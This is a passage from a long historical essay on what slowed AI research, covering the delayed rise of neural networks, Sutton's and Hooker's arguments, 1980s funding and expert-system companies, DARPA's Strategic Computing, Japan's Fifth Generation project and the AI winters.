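Schmidhuber credits Seppo Linnainmaa with publishing the general method of backpropagation in 1970 and Paul Werbos with proposing it for neural networks in 1982. Its usefulness was still not obvious in 1988, when Papert pointed out that a network trained this way needed 2,232 training steps to learn to tell whether two inputs were different, a task any programmer could do in one line of code.

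A conference on neural networks in June 1987 drew about 2,000 people, and DARPA commissioned a review of the field. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) was based on some 250 presentations given between October 1987 and February 1988. The review was not neutral, because its director, Bernard Widrow of Stanford, was a neural network pioneer and many leading supporters of the approach sat on its panels.

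Even so, the panels found few practical results. Four of 77 applications were in use. One spotted bad loans, one monitored a light-bulb production line and one recognized 100 spoken words. The fourth, and the most successful commercially, was a single artificial neuron that stabilized voice signals on long-distance telephone lines. In experiments, one network could tell sonar echoes of a cylinder from those of a rock 90% of the time, about as well as people or conventional programs. Another recognized vowels with the same error rate as the best conventional method.

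The study concluded that limited hardware was holding back important applications, and that without better machines the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness." But its own survey found that all four systems in use ran on personal computers, and that the applications it reviewed needed less speed and memory than existing simulators offered. The study attributed the small scale of the work to a lack of research money. Larger networks would have needed better machines, but in 1988 many researchers had not yet reached the limits of the ones they had.

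*Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*, in The Scientist, reports that the study suggested a budget of more than $400 million over eight years, or about $50 million a year. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reports that DARPA committed $33 million over 17 months, or about $23 million a year. DARPA would then decide whether to spend more. Companies were also spending millions, and some courses had to turn students away. Widrow told the newspaper, in *The Day of Brain-Like Computers Is Dawning*, that building a whole brain might take a thousand years but that useful applications would come within a decade.

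Neural networks were therefore no longer shunned by the end of the 1980s. They had a training method, conferences, companies and some public money. Bell Labs' digit reader went into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996, roughly when Widrow had expected practical results. But neural networks remained a minor part of AI until the 2010s.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument that the field chose the wrong research is Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, who had served on one of the DARPA study's panels, argues that general methods win in the long run if they can use more and more computing power, and he names two, search and learning. In his account, building in human knowledge improves a program at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off. The added complexity also makes it harder to take advantage of faster computers, and simpler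 methods running on bigger machines overtake the program.

His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In Go, decades of effort to encode human understanding proved irrelevant once programs combined large-scale search with learning from games against themselves. Cyc, with its 40 years of hand-written rules, is another example, though he does not mention it.

Sutton says that researchers went wrong by working as if the computing power available to them were constant. But it was nearly constant during the period that matters here, because of Moravec's "big freeze". Someone who decided in 1970 to wait for a computer fast enough to follow a road would have waited until the mid-1990s, far longer than the "typical research project" Sutton has in mind. A researcher who wanted results sooner had good reason to use human knowledge.

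The field had also tried general methods first, until the combinatorial explosion made them impractical. Researchers then turned from powerful reasoning procedures to representing knowledge, as Haigh describes in Communications of the ACM. Like Lenat, they assumed that people would have to write that knowledge down. Sutton's advice would have been most useful at that point, but only to researchers with enough computing power and text for machines to learn the knowledge instead.

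The examples supporting the bitter lesson were also chosen in hindsight. Genetic algorithms, which combine and select candidate solutions over many generations, were another general method that could use almost unlimited computing power. They were fashionable in the 1990s but did not become the basis of today's AI. A researcher choosing between them and neural networks could not have used the bitter lesson to decide.

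The winning methods still used some human knowledge. Hsu's team chose to improve Deep Blue's chess knowledge when it could have made the machine faster. Sutton himself notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same small detector everywhere in an image because an edge looks the same wherever it appears. His lesson describes well which methods eventually won, but it is weaker as a criticism of researchers in 1980, because following it would not have given them the powerful computers those methods needed.

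### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, puts less of the blame on researchers' judgement. She argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if a rival is better. Her main example is the "lost decades" of neural networks.

An ordinary processor fetches numbers from memory through a narrow channel. A network with a million weights has to fetch a million numbers for every example, and it may do only one multiplication and one addition with each, so the processor spends much of its time waiting. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers developed largely for video games, can do many of these multiplications at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two ordinary cores and four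 GPUs.

Software also favoured symbolic AI. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to learn Lisp or Prolog, programming languages that handle logical expressions well but are awkward for neural networks. Hooker finds no clearly suitable language for neural networks before Matlab in 1992.

She goes too far, though, when she writes that ordinary processors made it impossible to train networks with several layers. In 1989, LeCun's group trained one in three days on a workstation. She also says that the Connection Machine and Japan's Fifth Generation computers suited logic programming and were poor at neural networks. But the DARPA study included one talk about backpropagation on the Connection Machine and another about large neural networks on Cray supercomputers. Researchers could use these machines for learning, even if the machines were not ideal for it.

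*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that the dominant approach in a field also shapes the tools people build. Because symbolic AI was already popular, two companies that grew out of MIT sold expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, which made symbolic AI still more convenient. Similarly, *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimized for Transformers may hold back rival kinds of model.

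Several groups built chips for neural networks in the 1980s, but ordinary processors soon overtook them, as they did the special machines for robot vision. Hooker adds that there were too few buyers to pay for the next version. Video games later created a mass market for parallel chips, which neural network researchers could buy cheaply. Part of the delay was therefore due to the economics of chips, which AI researchers did not control, and had little to do with whether they believed in learning.

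### Narrow results and fashionable methods

Minsky and Nils Nilsson, a Stanford researcher and textbook author, complained that researchers gave up on general intelligence because universities rewarded narrow results that could be published quickly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks also saw a retreat into specialized problems. In 1991 he wrote, "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more."

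Papert suggests why narrow work was easier to defend. He wrote that a short flight is still a flight, but people call a little intelligence stupidity. A program that knows a little about everything will fail to answer most of a visitor's questions, while one that knows a great deal about blood infections can match a specialist, and its author can report a success rate. By 1969 sponsors' funding was pushing the field towards narrow achievements, while also rewarding claims that they would lead to something broader.

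Around 2001 Minsky also made nearly the opposite complaint, that researchers were neglecting central problems such as common sense in favour of popular methods such as neural networks and genetic algorithms. The neglect was real, since McCarthy had found nobody in the Fifth Generation project working on common sense. But neural networks later supplied much of the common sense Minsky wanted.

The complaint about narrow work has a similar weakness, because neural networks improved largely through narrow tasks with clear scores, such as reading postcodes, transcribing speech and sorting photographs. According to Communications of the ACM, the attention mechanism, which lets a network pick out the relevant parts of a text, came from work on machine translation. It is now central to the Transformers behind today's general-purpose models. Cyc, by contrast, aimed at general intelligence from the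 start. Academic incentives probably did discourage ambitious projects, but the narrow projects they encouraged turned out to be a good way to develop general methods.

### Why the revival took so long to pay off

The strongest evidence against blaming the choice of research is the 26 years between the 1986 backpropagation paper and AlexNet's victory in 2012. In that time, people who believed in neural networks and knew how to train them could not make them clearly better than the alternatives at most tasks. Hinton, who led much of this work, later blamed computers that were far too slow, datasets that were far too small and some technical mistakes, including poor starting values for the weights and the wrong kind of unit.

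The choice of unit mattered because of the multiplication in backpropagation. A common smooth unit gave an output of

1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where z is the weighted sum of its inputs. The slope of this curve is never more than 1/4. If the weights are around 1, each layer therefore shrinks the training signal to a quarter or less, and after ten layers at most

(1/4)¹⁰ ≈ 1/1,000,000

of it is left. The early layers hardly learn. A simpler unit, which outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, has a slope of 1 whenever it is on, so the signal can pass through without shrinking in this way.

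The Japanese researcher Kunihiko Fukushima introduced that simpler unit in 1969, according to Schmidhuber, and Stephen Hanson proposed a forerunner of dropout in 1990. With more people working on neural networks, someone might have noticed sooner how useful these ideas were. But in Karpathy's experiment with the 1989 digit reader, adding dropout and the simpler unit removed only about a quarter of the remaining errors, a far smaller improvement than the one between the networks of 1989 and those of 2012.

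Faster computers sometimes made special training techniques unnecessary. Before 2010, many researchers thought that networks with many layers needed a preparatory stage of training. That year, Schmidhuber's group set a record on the MNIST digits using ordinary backpropagation on GPUs. The method was decades old, and the main change was the amount of training the group could do.

But resistance to neural networks continued after 1986. Symbolic researchers still dominated AI's main professional society, and neural network specialists mostly met elsewhere. In 2009 Hinton and two students spent a summer applying neural networks to speech at Microsoft. According to an account that Haigh cites, within months they matched a system the company had worked on for more than a decade. That suggests large companies could have gained from neural networks somewhat earlier if they had been more willing to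 try them.

### What could earlier support have changed?

Reading handwriting is the most plausible case. The training method was in print in 1970, 19 years before LeCun's group used it to read digits. If their workstation ran at about 10 MIPS, their three-day training would have taken a month on a 1970s laboratory computer shared by many people. A determined group could have done it, but each failed attempt would have taken another month. Better support in the 1970s might have produced a working digit reader several years earlier.

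In speech recognition, IBM did make a different choice. The success of its statistical method shows that other researchers were too quick to assume that speech recognition needed hand-written knowledge. But most university laboratories could not have obtained the computers and text that IBM used, even if they had chosen the same method.

For conversation, the supply of computing power sets a limit. In 2007 all the world's general-purpose computers would have needed 13 hours to train GPT-3, so a thousandth of them would have needed

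13 × 1,000 = 13,000 hours,

or about a year and a half. That would already have been an extraordinary project, and in 2000 it would have been out of the question. Unless a much smaller model can converse as well, the best possible research policy could have brought this ability forward by perhaps a decade from 2020. It could not have met the deadlines of the 1980s.

These are guesses about what would have happened. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to work out whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. It is equally hard to know what several hundred more researchers would have discovered. They might have found the simpler unit and better starting weights by 1980, or persuaded a chip maker to build something like a GPU. They might also have spent those years on networks too small to show any advantage, then given up again.

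## Did funding and commercial incentives hold AI back?

Some people who blame money for AI's slow progress say that funders gave too little, others that they stopped paying before the work was finished, and others that they paid for the wrong things. The 1980s provide evidence on each complaint, because governments and companies suddenly gave AI far more money than before, asked for particular products in return, and then lost interest.

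### Spending then and now

Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, report that DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research for its Strategic Computing programme between 1983 and 1993. DARPA commissioned their history but withdrew its support before they finished, and they never got full access to its records. Much of the $1 billion went on chips and parallel computers. DARPA's yearly budget for AI rose from $14 million to $44 million. Newspapers reported in 1992 that the Japanese government had spent a little over $400 million on the Fifth Generation project. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts commercial investment in AI at about $1 billion in 1985 alone.

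For a few years, the field was shorter of researchers than of money. Companies hired students out of graduate school with salaries of $30,000, and one observer warned that Ron Ohlander, who managed AI at DARPA, might end up with more money than scientists to spend it on.

By today's standards these were still small sums. Senator cites Stanford's AI Index for corporate investment of more than $252 billion in 2024. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta reported capital spending of roughly $400 billion for 2025, much of it on data centres for AI. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026), so its costs were about $21 billion. American consumer prices have roughly tripled since 1985, which gives these approximate comparisons:

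| Spending | In dollars of the time | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's AI budget, one year of the boom | $44 million | $140 million |
| Fifth Generation project, ten years | $400 million | $1.2 billion |
| Strategic Computing, ten years | $1 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Commercial investment in AI, 1985 | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Corporate investment in AI, 2024 | $252 billion | $265 billion |
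| Capital spending of four companies, 2025 | $400 billion | $410 billion |
| OpenAI's costs, three months of 2026 | $21 billion | $21 billion |

The figures do not all measure the same thing, since the 2024 figure includes company takeovers and the 2025 figure includes equipment for ordinary cloud computing. But the difference in scale is clear. OpenAI now spends as much every 12 days as Strategic Computing did in ten years.

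More money in 1985 would have bought less progress than this suggests. Suppose investors had spent as much that year as they did in 2024, after inflation. They would have had about 85 times as much money. If they had spent all of it on computers, whose price halved every 18 months to two years, they would have gained

log₂(85) ≈ 6.4 halvings, or about 10 to 13 years.

Researchers would have had the computing power of the late 1990s. That might have brought automated dictation and driving forward by several years, but it would have been far too little to train a program like GPT-3. The money could also have paid for more researchers, and nobody can calculate what they would have discovered.

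As Moravec pointed out in 1998, nobody at the time had a good reason to spend so much on computing power for AI. Even if a roughly $20 million supercomputer could have imitated one person, its owner would have had little use for the imitation when millions of real people could be hired for far less. At Brooks's figure of $100,000 a year per programmer, the same money would have employed 200 programmers for a year. Physicists, by contrast, had calculations that only a supercomputer could do. Moravec concluded that AI would have to wait for computing to become cheap. On this view, AI was short of computing power because buying it made no economic sense, even for generous or far-sighted funders.

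### DEC's expert system

The most celebrated success of the 1980s AI boom was XCON, DEC's program for configuring VAX computers. XCON checked customers' orders and added any missing parts the machine needed, such as a filler that passes signals through an unused slot. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon (no relation to Drew McDermott of the "Dark Ages" panel) built the first version with 480 rules. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that DEC later boasted of saving more than $40 million a year with XCON and a related system.

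By 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. At $100,000 each, the staff would have cost about $6 million a year, so the systems were well worth having if DEC's figure for the savings is right. But DEC was a large manufacturer with an unusually complicated product. A company that saved a tenth as much would have lost money on a staff of that size.

Somebody who helped bring XCON into DEC described the work in a reader's comment on Software Memories' *AI memories*, an industry analyst's recollections of the period. McDermott would interview an expert and add some new rules, and the program would then get stuck in an endless loop whose cause took hours to find. Eventually the programmers added a counter that rose as rules ran, and made the rules depend on it to force them to run in a fixed order. This gave up one of the main attractions of an expert system, that the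 engine chooses the next rule and nobody has to plan the sequence. Ordinary program code, outside the rules, handled some of the hardest parts of the job.

This account is one person's memory from decades later, and the same person called XCON "quite useful". But it fits the size of DEC's maintenance staff, and it suggests that other buyers could not expect to repeat DEC's success just by buying the same kind of software.

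### Why empty shells sold poorly

Most of the new AI companies tried to sell shells, which are expert systems without the knowledge. A shell has an inference engine and tools for writing rules, and the customer supplies the rules. Teknowledge, for example, sold a shell for personal computers for $12,000.

Investors liked expert-system shells because a copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, whereas a consultant can serve only one customer at a time. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis on the industry, reports that the four best-known sellers had each raised between $11 million and $29 million by 1986. Their backers included General Motors, Ford, Boeing and Lockheed, so they were not short of capital.

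Most of the cost of an expert system lay in acquiring the knowledge, as Senator explains, and buyers of a shell had to do that themselves. Teknowledge's standard demonstration was a wine adviser with about 40 rules. When the analyst at Software Memories suggested something more serious, the company said it lacked the resources. The analyst, who had earned a record bonus for helping Teknowledge raise money, later regretted not taking this as a warning.

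Customers who did write rules had trouble connecting them to company records. Many shells used Lisp, but the records were in databases that used other languages. Someone had to write software to link the two, and programmers who knew Lisp were rare and expensive. Phillips found that very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s went into regular use.

The market therefore grew much more slowly than forecasters expected. In 1986 their estimates of AI sales in 1990 ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion. Actual sales were around $400 million, a fifth of the lowest estimate, though Phillips warns that reliable figures are hard to find. Prices also fell sharply. Palladian, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, charged $136,000 a copy for a program that advised manufacturers on strategy. In 1987 it sold the whole product to a competitor for $30,000, and by 1990 a version for personal computers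 cost $4,000.

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store records in linked tables and came onto the market at about the same time. Both began as bold ideas that many people thought impractical, then led to impressive prototypes and to startups with close ties to universities. But database companies such as Oracle thrived, while most buyers of expert systems never developed the skills to use them. This comparison makes it hard to blame the market for being hostile to new software from universities. The outcomes may have differed because a company that bought a database already had customers' names and invoices to put in it, while a company that bought an expert-system shell first had to work out the rules to put in it.

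Phillips puts more of the blame on the founders, many of them academics who talked to customers about methods of inference when the customers wanted a problem solved. Some later companies avoided this mistake. Trilogy, which Stanford students founded in 1990, sold a program that configured sales orders, as XCON did, and came with much of the knowledge already built in. Its first big contract, with Hewlett-Packard, was worth $3.5 million. Better-managed companies could therefore make money from expert systems, but they did so by choosing a suitable narrow task, which did not bring a general adviser any closer.

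### The end of the Lisp machine

A second group of companies sold computers with circuits designed for Lisp. The language attaches a label to each piece of data to show whether it is, for example, a number or a word. This makes it easy to change a program while it is running, but an ordinary computer needs extra instructions to check the labels. Tom Knight and Richard Greenblatt of MIT's AI laboratory built a machine that handled Lisp efficiently, and by 1976 they had half a dozen copies of an improved version. Other laboratories wanted them too, and in 1980 members of the MIT laboratory started two rival companies, Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) and Symbolics.

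Lisp machines were very good for their time, with windows, a mouse and excellent tools for finding errors. They were also expensive. LMI sold about a dozen in its first year at $100,000 each. By 1986 the market had reached $200 million, and Symbolics had 58% of it.

Then general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun caught up. They sold in much larger numbers, so their makers could spread the cost of new chips over more customers. Phillips reports that the price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, a factor of 3.5. The price of computing in general fell by a factor of 8 to 16 over six years, though the comparison understates Symbolics' progress because its machines also got faster. Knight thought a Symbolics machine was still much more productive to work with than a Sun, but it cost about twice as much, and customers could run Lisp on the Sun.

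LMI filed for bankruptcy in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993. By the end of the 1990s, an ordinary DEC workstation could emulate a Symbolics machine at about the speed of the original.

The collapse hurt the companies and their investors, but it probably did little to slow AI. Researchers who lost their Lisp machines could buy cheaper computers from the rest of the industry, and these soon ran the same programs just as fast.

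### What Strategic Computing promised

Robert Kahn, who headed DARPA's computing office, wanted to pay for better chips, computers and AI software, and then see what they made possible. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, did not think he could persuade Congress to fund that. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Cooper built the proposal around three military products: a self-driving vehicle, a Pilot's Associate to help aircrew make decisions, and a system to help naval commanders plan battles. Each had dates and milestones. Kahn thought nobody could schedule research this way, but he gave in.

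All three products needed expert systems. Those of the early 1980s had up to about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 rules a second. DARPA promised 30,000 rules at 12,000 a second, or 120 to 240 times the speed. This was less ambitious than it sounds, because computers that doubled in power every 18 months would be 100 times as fast after ten years in any case. Filling a system with 30,000 rules was harder. It had taken 20 person-years to write 475 rules for MYCIN, a medical program of the early 1970s. At that rate, 30,000 would take

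30,000 × 20 / 475 ≈ 1,260 person-years.

DARPA hoped to reduce the work with what Roland and Shiman call a "generic expert system", a shell that a programmer could load with knowledge of any subject. It would learn new facts, plan ahead, reason from uncertain information and explain its conclusions. DARPA gave the job to Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two Californian startups that Feigenbaum had helped to found. Their first contracts were worth $1.8 million and $1.3 million. Roland and Shiman find it remarkable that these were the best proposals DARPA received.

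Hayes-Roth, who had become Teknowledge's second full-time employee in 1980, led the work there. His team tried to build a program that would let many different kinds of software work together, but it was late and did less than he had promised. It was also written in Lisp, but General Motors, one of Teknowledge's main investors, wanted software in C, a more common language. Hayes-Roth accepted responsibility and went back to consulting. IntelliCorp's researchers built several of the parts they had promised but could not make them work as one system.

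In 1993 Hayes-Roth wrote that the expert systems of the time had "no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence". About nine years earlier, in his survey of the industry, he had expected steady, rapid growth until the turn of the century.

Faster computers did become available. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, credits the Strategic Computing Initiative with showing that people could build, program and sell machines with thousands of processors. But expert systems could not use the new hardware, because adding rules made them harder to manage and they stayed brittle outside their own subjects. According to the reviewer, there was nothing anyone could do with an expert system even on a machine a million times as fast.

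Faster hardware helped with narrow jobs whose rules were well understood, though it did not help anyone write down more of what experts knew. In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated its version of the Pilot's Associate in a simulated cockpit. The program dealt with a stuck fuel valve, made a new plan when the situation changed and advised the pilot on how to evade an attack, but it needed 180 minutes to work through a 30-minute flight. A computer six times as fast would have kept up, and at the usual rate of improvement one would have arrived in four or five years. The air force was pleased enough to continue the project, but the Pilot's Associate never went into service.

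### How milestones narrowed the work on the vehicle

DARPA's self-driving vehicle is the clearest example of how the wrong incentives can distort research. Clint Kelly, who managed the military products, asked vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. He thought their answers were too cautious and "added twenty percent". The researchers objected, and he settled for a schedule that they still considered too hard.

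In August 1984 DARPA gave the main contract, worth $10.6 million, to the aerospace company Martin Marietta. Universities were supposed to provide the vision software, but they got their contracts last, and MIT had to wait until August 1985. By then the vehicle had given its first public demonstration. DARPA had added that demonstration to the original plan, perhaps so that it would coincide with budget hearings in Congress.

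Martin Marietta could not risk a public failure, so it bought most of the vehicle's parts off the shelf. In May 1985 the vehicle, a box nearly three metres wide on eight wheels, followed a fairly straight road for 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace. The next demonstration, six months later, required it to reach ten kilometres an hour, follow a sharp curve and turn at a junction.

The vision program behaved differently from one day to the next. Low autumn sun glittered on pebbles in the road surface and confused it. So did shadows, patches of new asphalt, and dirt that other vehicles had carried onto the road. The engineers tried one method after another:

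- One program assumed that the road was perfectly flat. It was fast but inaccurate, and it failed on hills.
- Another could cope with hills but not with curves.
- A third could manage both, but it was too slow for the vehicle's computers.

The engineers had little time to look for a general solution, because another demonstration was always coming. They ran more than 400 tests in two months before one of them. Increasingly, they wrote software only to pass the next milestone. The obstacle-avoidance program worked only on roads, so its makers could not even test it in a car park. DARPA had also meant the vehicle to be a laboratory for university researchers, but the vehicle was usually busy, and Martin Marietta's computers did not run the operating system that academics used. Chuck Thorpe of Carnegie Mellon complained that demonstrations were displacing the programme's scientific goals. Because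 the milestones rewarded speed, he and his colleagues feared that nobody would study questions best investigated slowly, such as how to divide an image into objects.

A better schedule would have produced better research, but probably not a self-driving vehicle by 1993. DARPA estimated that the vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second. The available computers managed 30 to 40 million, which made them 250 to 3,300 times too slow. At one doubling every 18 months, closing that gap would take 12 to 18 years, until sometime between 1995 and 2001. DARPA was counting on its own parallel computers to close it sooner.

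Ohlander had foreseen that the main contractor would be too busy with demonstrations, so he also paid for a small separate vehicle at Carnegie Mellon. He later said that he wanted to see what a university could do "with a lot less money". This work led to the Navlab vehicles, which were making long road trips in the 1990s, after Martin Marietta's vehicle had disappeared. The same agency had funded both projects, and the cheaper one, which was under less pressure to perform in public, turned out to be more useful.

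### What the billion dollars bought

Strategic Computing's results varied a great deal from one field to another:

| Field | Aim | Result by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | One shell for any subject | No such shell; each project wrote its own software |
| Vision | Scouting in changing surroundings | DARPA gave up this aim by 1987 |
| Speech recognition | 10,000 words from any speaker, with moderate noise | Working systems |
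| Understanding written English | Questions and reports in military language | Better than planned |
| Parallel computers | Large gains in speed | Working machines that companies could sell |

All five had the same sponsor in the same decade, but speech recognition did well because researchers had a statistical method that improved with more data and faster machines. Vision and expert systems had nothing comparable. If DARPA's money or management had been the main obstacle, all five should have fared about equally badly. Roland and Shiman conclude, in a passage that *ARPA and SCI* quotes at length, that the programme "went where the technology allowed". They had started out sceptical that technology follows its own course regardless of who is in charge, and the reviewer thinks they accepted the idea reluctantly. They also mention frequent changes of management and political interference,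 either of which could have disrupted such a complicated plan.

Money still mattered. Without it there would have been less speech research and no Carnegie Mellon vehicle. In 1990 an expert system called DART helped the American military plan the rapid movement of troops and supplies to the Persian Gulf. According to *ARPA and SCI*, DART saved the Defense Department more than the whole of Strategic Computing had cost. Phillips, whose thesis Winston supervised, writes that Ascent Technology, which Winston had co-founded, wrote the system in ten weeks. Logistics suited an expert system far better than driving did, because it follows explicit rules and the military already had the data.

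### The Fifth Generation project

Japan spent less than half as much as DARPA and concentrated on fewer ideas. Its planners relied on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows, and on parallel machines to run it quickly. They built such machines, as John McCarthy had expected in 1983, but did not produce computers that could converse, learn or understand pictures.

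Roland and Shiman credit the project with strengthening computer research in Japan, but it did not put the country ahead of the United States. Even some supporters of Strategic Computing thought the Japanese had been going in the wrong direction before America responded. Phillips lists other explanations from the literature: expectations were too high, Japan was not used to this kind of research institute, and many Japanese researchers were unenthusiastic. A 1987 book argued that the real motive was more modest. Western computers handled Japanese writing badly, and the planners hoped to get round the problem with machines that understood speech and ordinary language.

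The two programmes differed in size, management and the companies involved, but both produced better parallel computers without the intelligent software meant to run on them. Mistakes particular to either government are therefore unlikely to explain the failure. The comparison is weaker evidence on whether the money went to the right approach, because both programmes relied on rules and logic that people had written.

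### How many AI winters were there?

Whether unstable funding slowed AI depends partly on how often funders abandoned it. Senator accepts the usual history of two AI winters. He says the first lasted from the mid-1970s to 1980, after logic had failed on real problems and a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill had criticized British research. Phillips adds that Britain needed ten years to recover, and that in the 1970s DARPA began funding specific projects instead of whole laboratories or individuals.

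Haigh denies that the first AI winter happened, arguing that the 1970s were a time of steady growth for AI researchers despite prominent critics. AI was also spreading through universities. In 1968 the main American computing society recommended an AI course only for master's students and a few specialized undergraduates. By 1978 its model curriculum included an AI elective covering basic techniques and recommended teaching some Lisp to all students.

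These accounts can be reconciled because Senator and Phillips write mainly about what sponsors did, while Haigh writes about the size of the research community. Britain could cut its laboratories, and DARPA could cancel its speech programme, while more people elsewhere took up the subject. The field kept growing, so it is very unlikely to have lost a whole decade for lack of money, although particular laboratories and lines of research did suffer.

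Nobody disputes the slump after 1987. Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office that September. He believed that AI had no general principles and that expert systems worked only through clever programming for each case. On his first trip to the west coast, he gave each project leader at most 15 minutes to justify the project's funding. He let the contracts for expert-system shells run out. By the early 1990s, DARPA had redirected its computer research towards scientific calculation.

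Haigh uses word counts to show how long the slump lasted. By 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the 1980s peak. No Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, went to AI research between 1995 and 2010. Senator, however, thinks the winter was over by the mid-1990s, and sales held up better than the field's reputation. The US Department of Commerce estimated the world market for AI systems at $900 million in 1994, more than twice Phillips's figure for 1990, though the two figures may not cover the same products. In South Korea, funding and publications were rising while the United States cut back.

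Sudden cuts did some damage. Richard Fikes, who led the research at IntelliCorp, left for Stanford in October 1987 in search of steadier funding. Without him, each researcher worked on a separate part of the program and nobody made the parts fit together. But the program was already in trouble before he left.

Two longer cases suggest that interruptions in funding were not the main problem. DARPA stopped paying for speech recognition for about ten years, yet IBM's group kept going on company money and developed the method that everyone later adopted. Cyc, by contrast, had support from companies and government agencies for 40 years, longer than almost any other AI project, and still did not achieve general intelligence. Steady funding mattered less than having a method that could improve. Nobody can know how many promising methods lacked a company like IBM to fund them. Neural networks were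 neglected for much longer, and the people who gave up on them in the 1960s and 1970s left few records of what they might have done next.

### Did the boom draw people away from research?

The sudden wealth of the early 1980s may also have slowed AI by drawing people away from research. Feigenbaum set up a master's degree at Stanford to train students for practical work in AI instead of academic careers, and at least one graduate, Conrad Bock, had his choice of job offers in 1983. Feigenbaum also invited nineteen other computer scientists, most of them Stanford colleagues, to found Teknowledge with him. Each put in a few thousand dollars and expected to do some work for the company, which left less time for research problems such as learning and common sense.

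Application work also taught researchers things they might not have learned in a laboratory. XCON showed how hard a large set of rules is to maintain, and Martin Marietta's vehicle showed what sunlight and dirt do to a vision program. Bock, who went to IntelliCorp, said that working on its shell had given him the equivalent of a doctorate. Senator describes another harm, which came from AI scientists believing they were so scarce that they could choose among sponsors. He thinks this attitude probably put off many people who might have supported the field later.

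It is hard to say how much research the commercial AI boom displaced. Most of the students who left for industry had learned from textbooks that ignored neural networks, and their professors worked on rules and logic. If the students had stayed at university, most would probably have written more expert systems.
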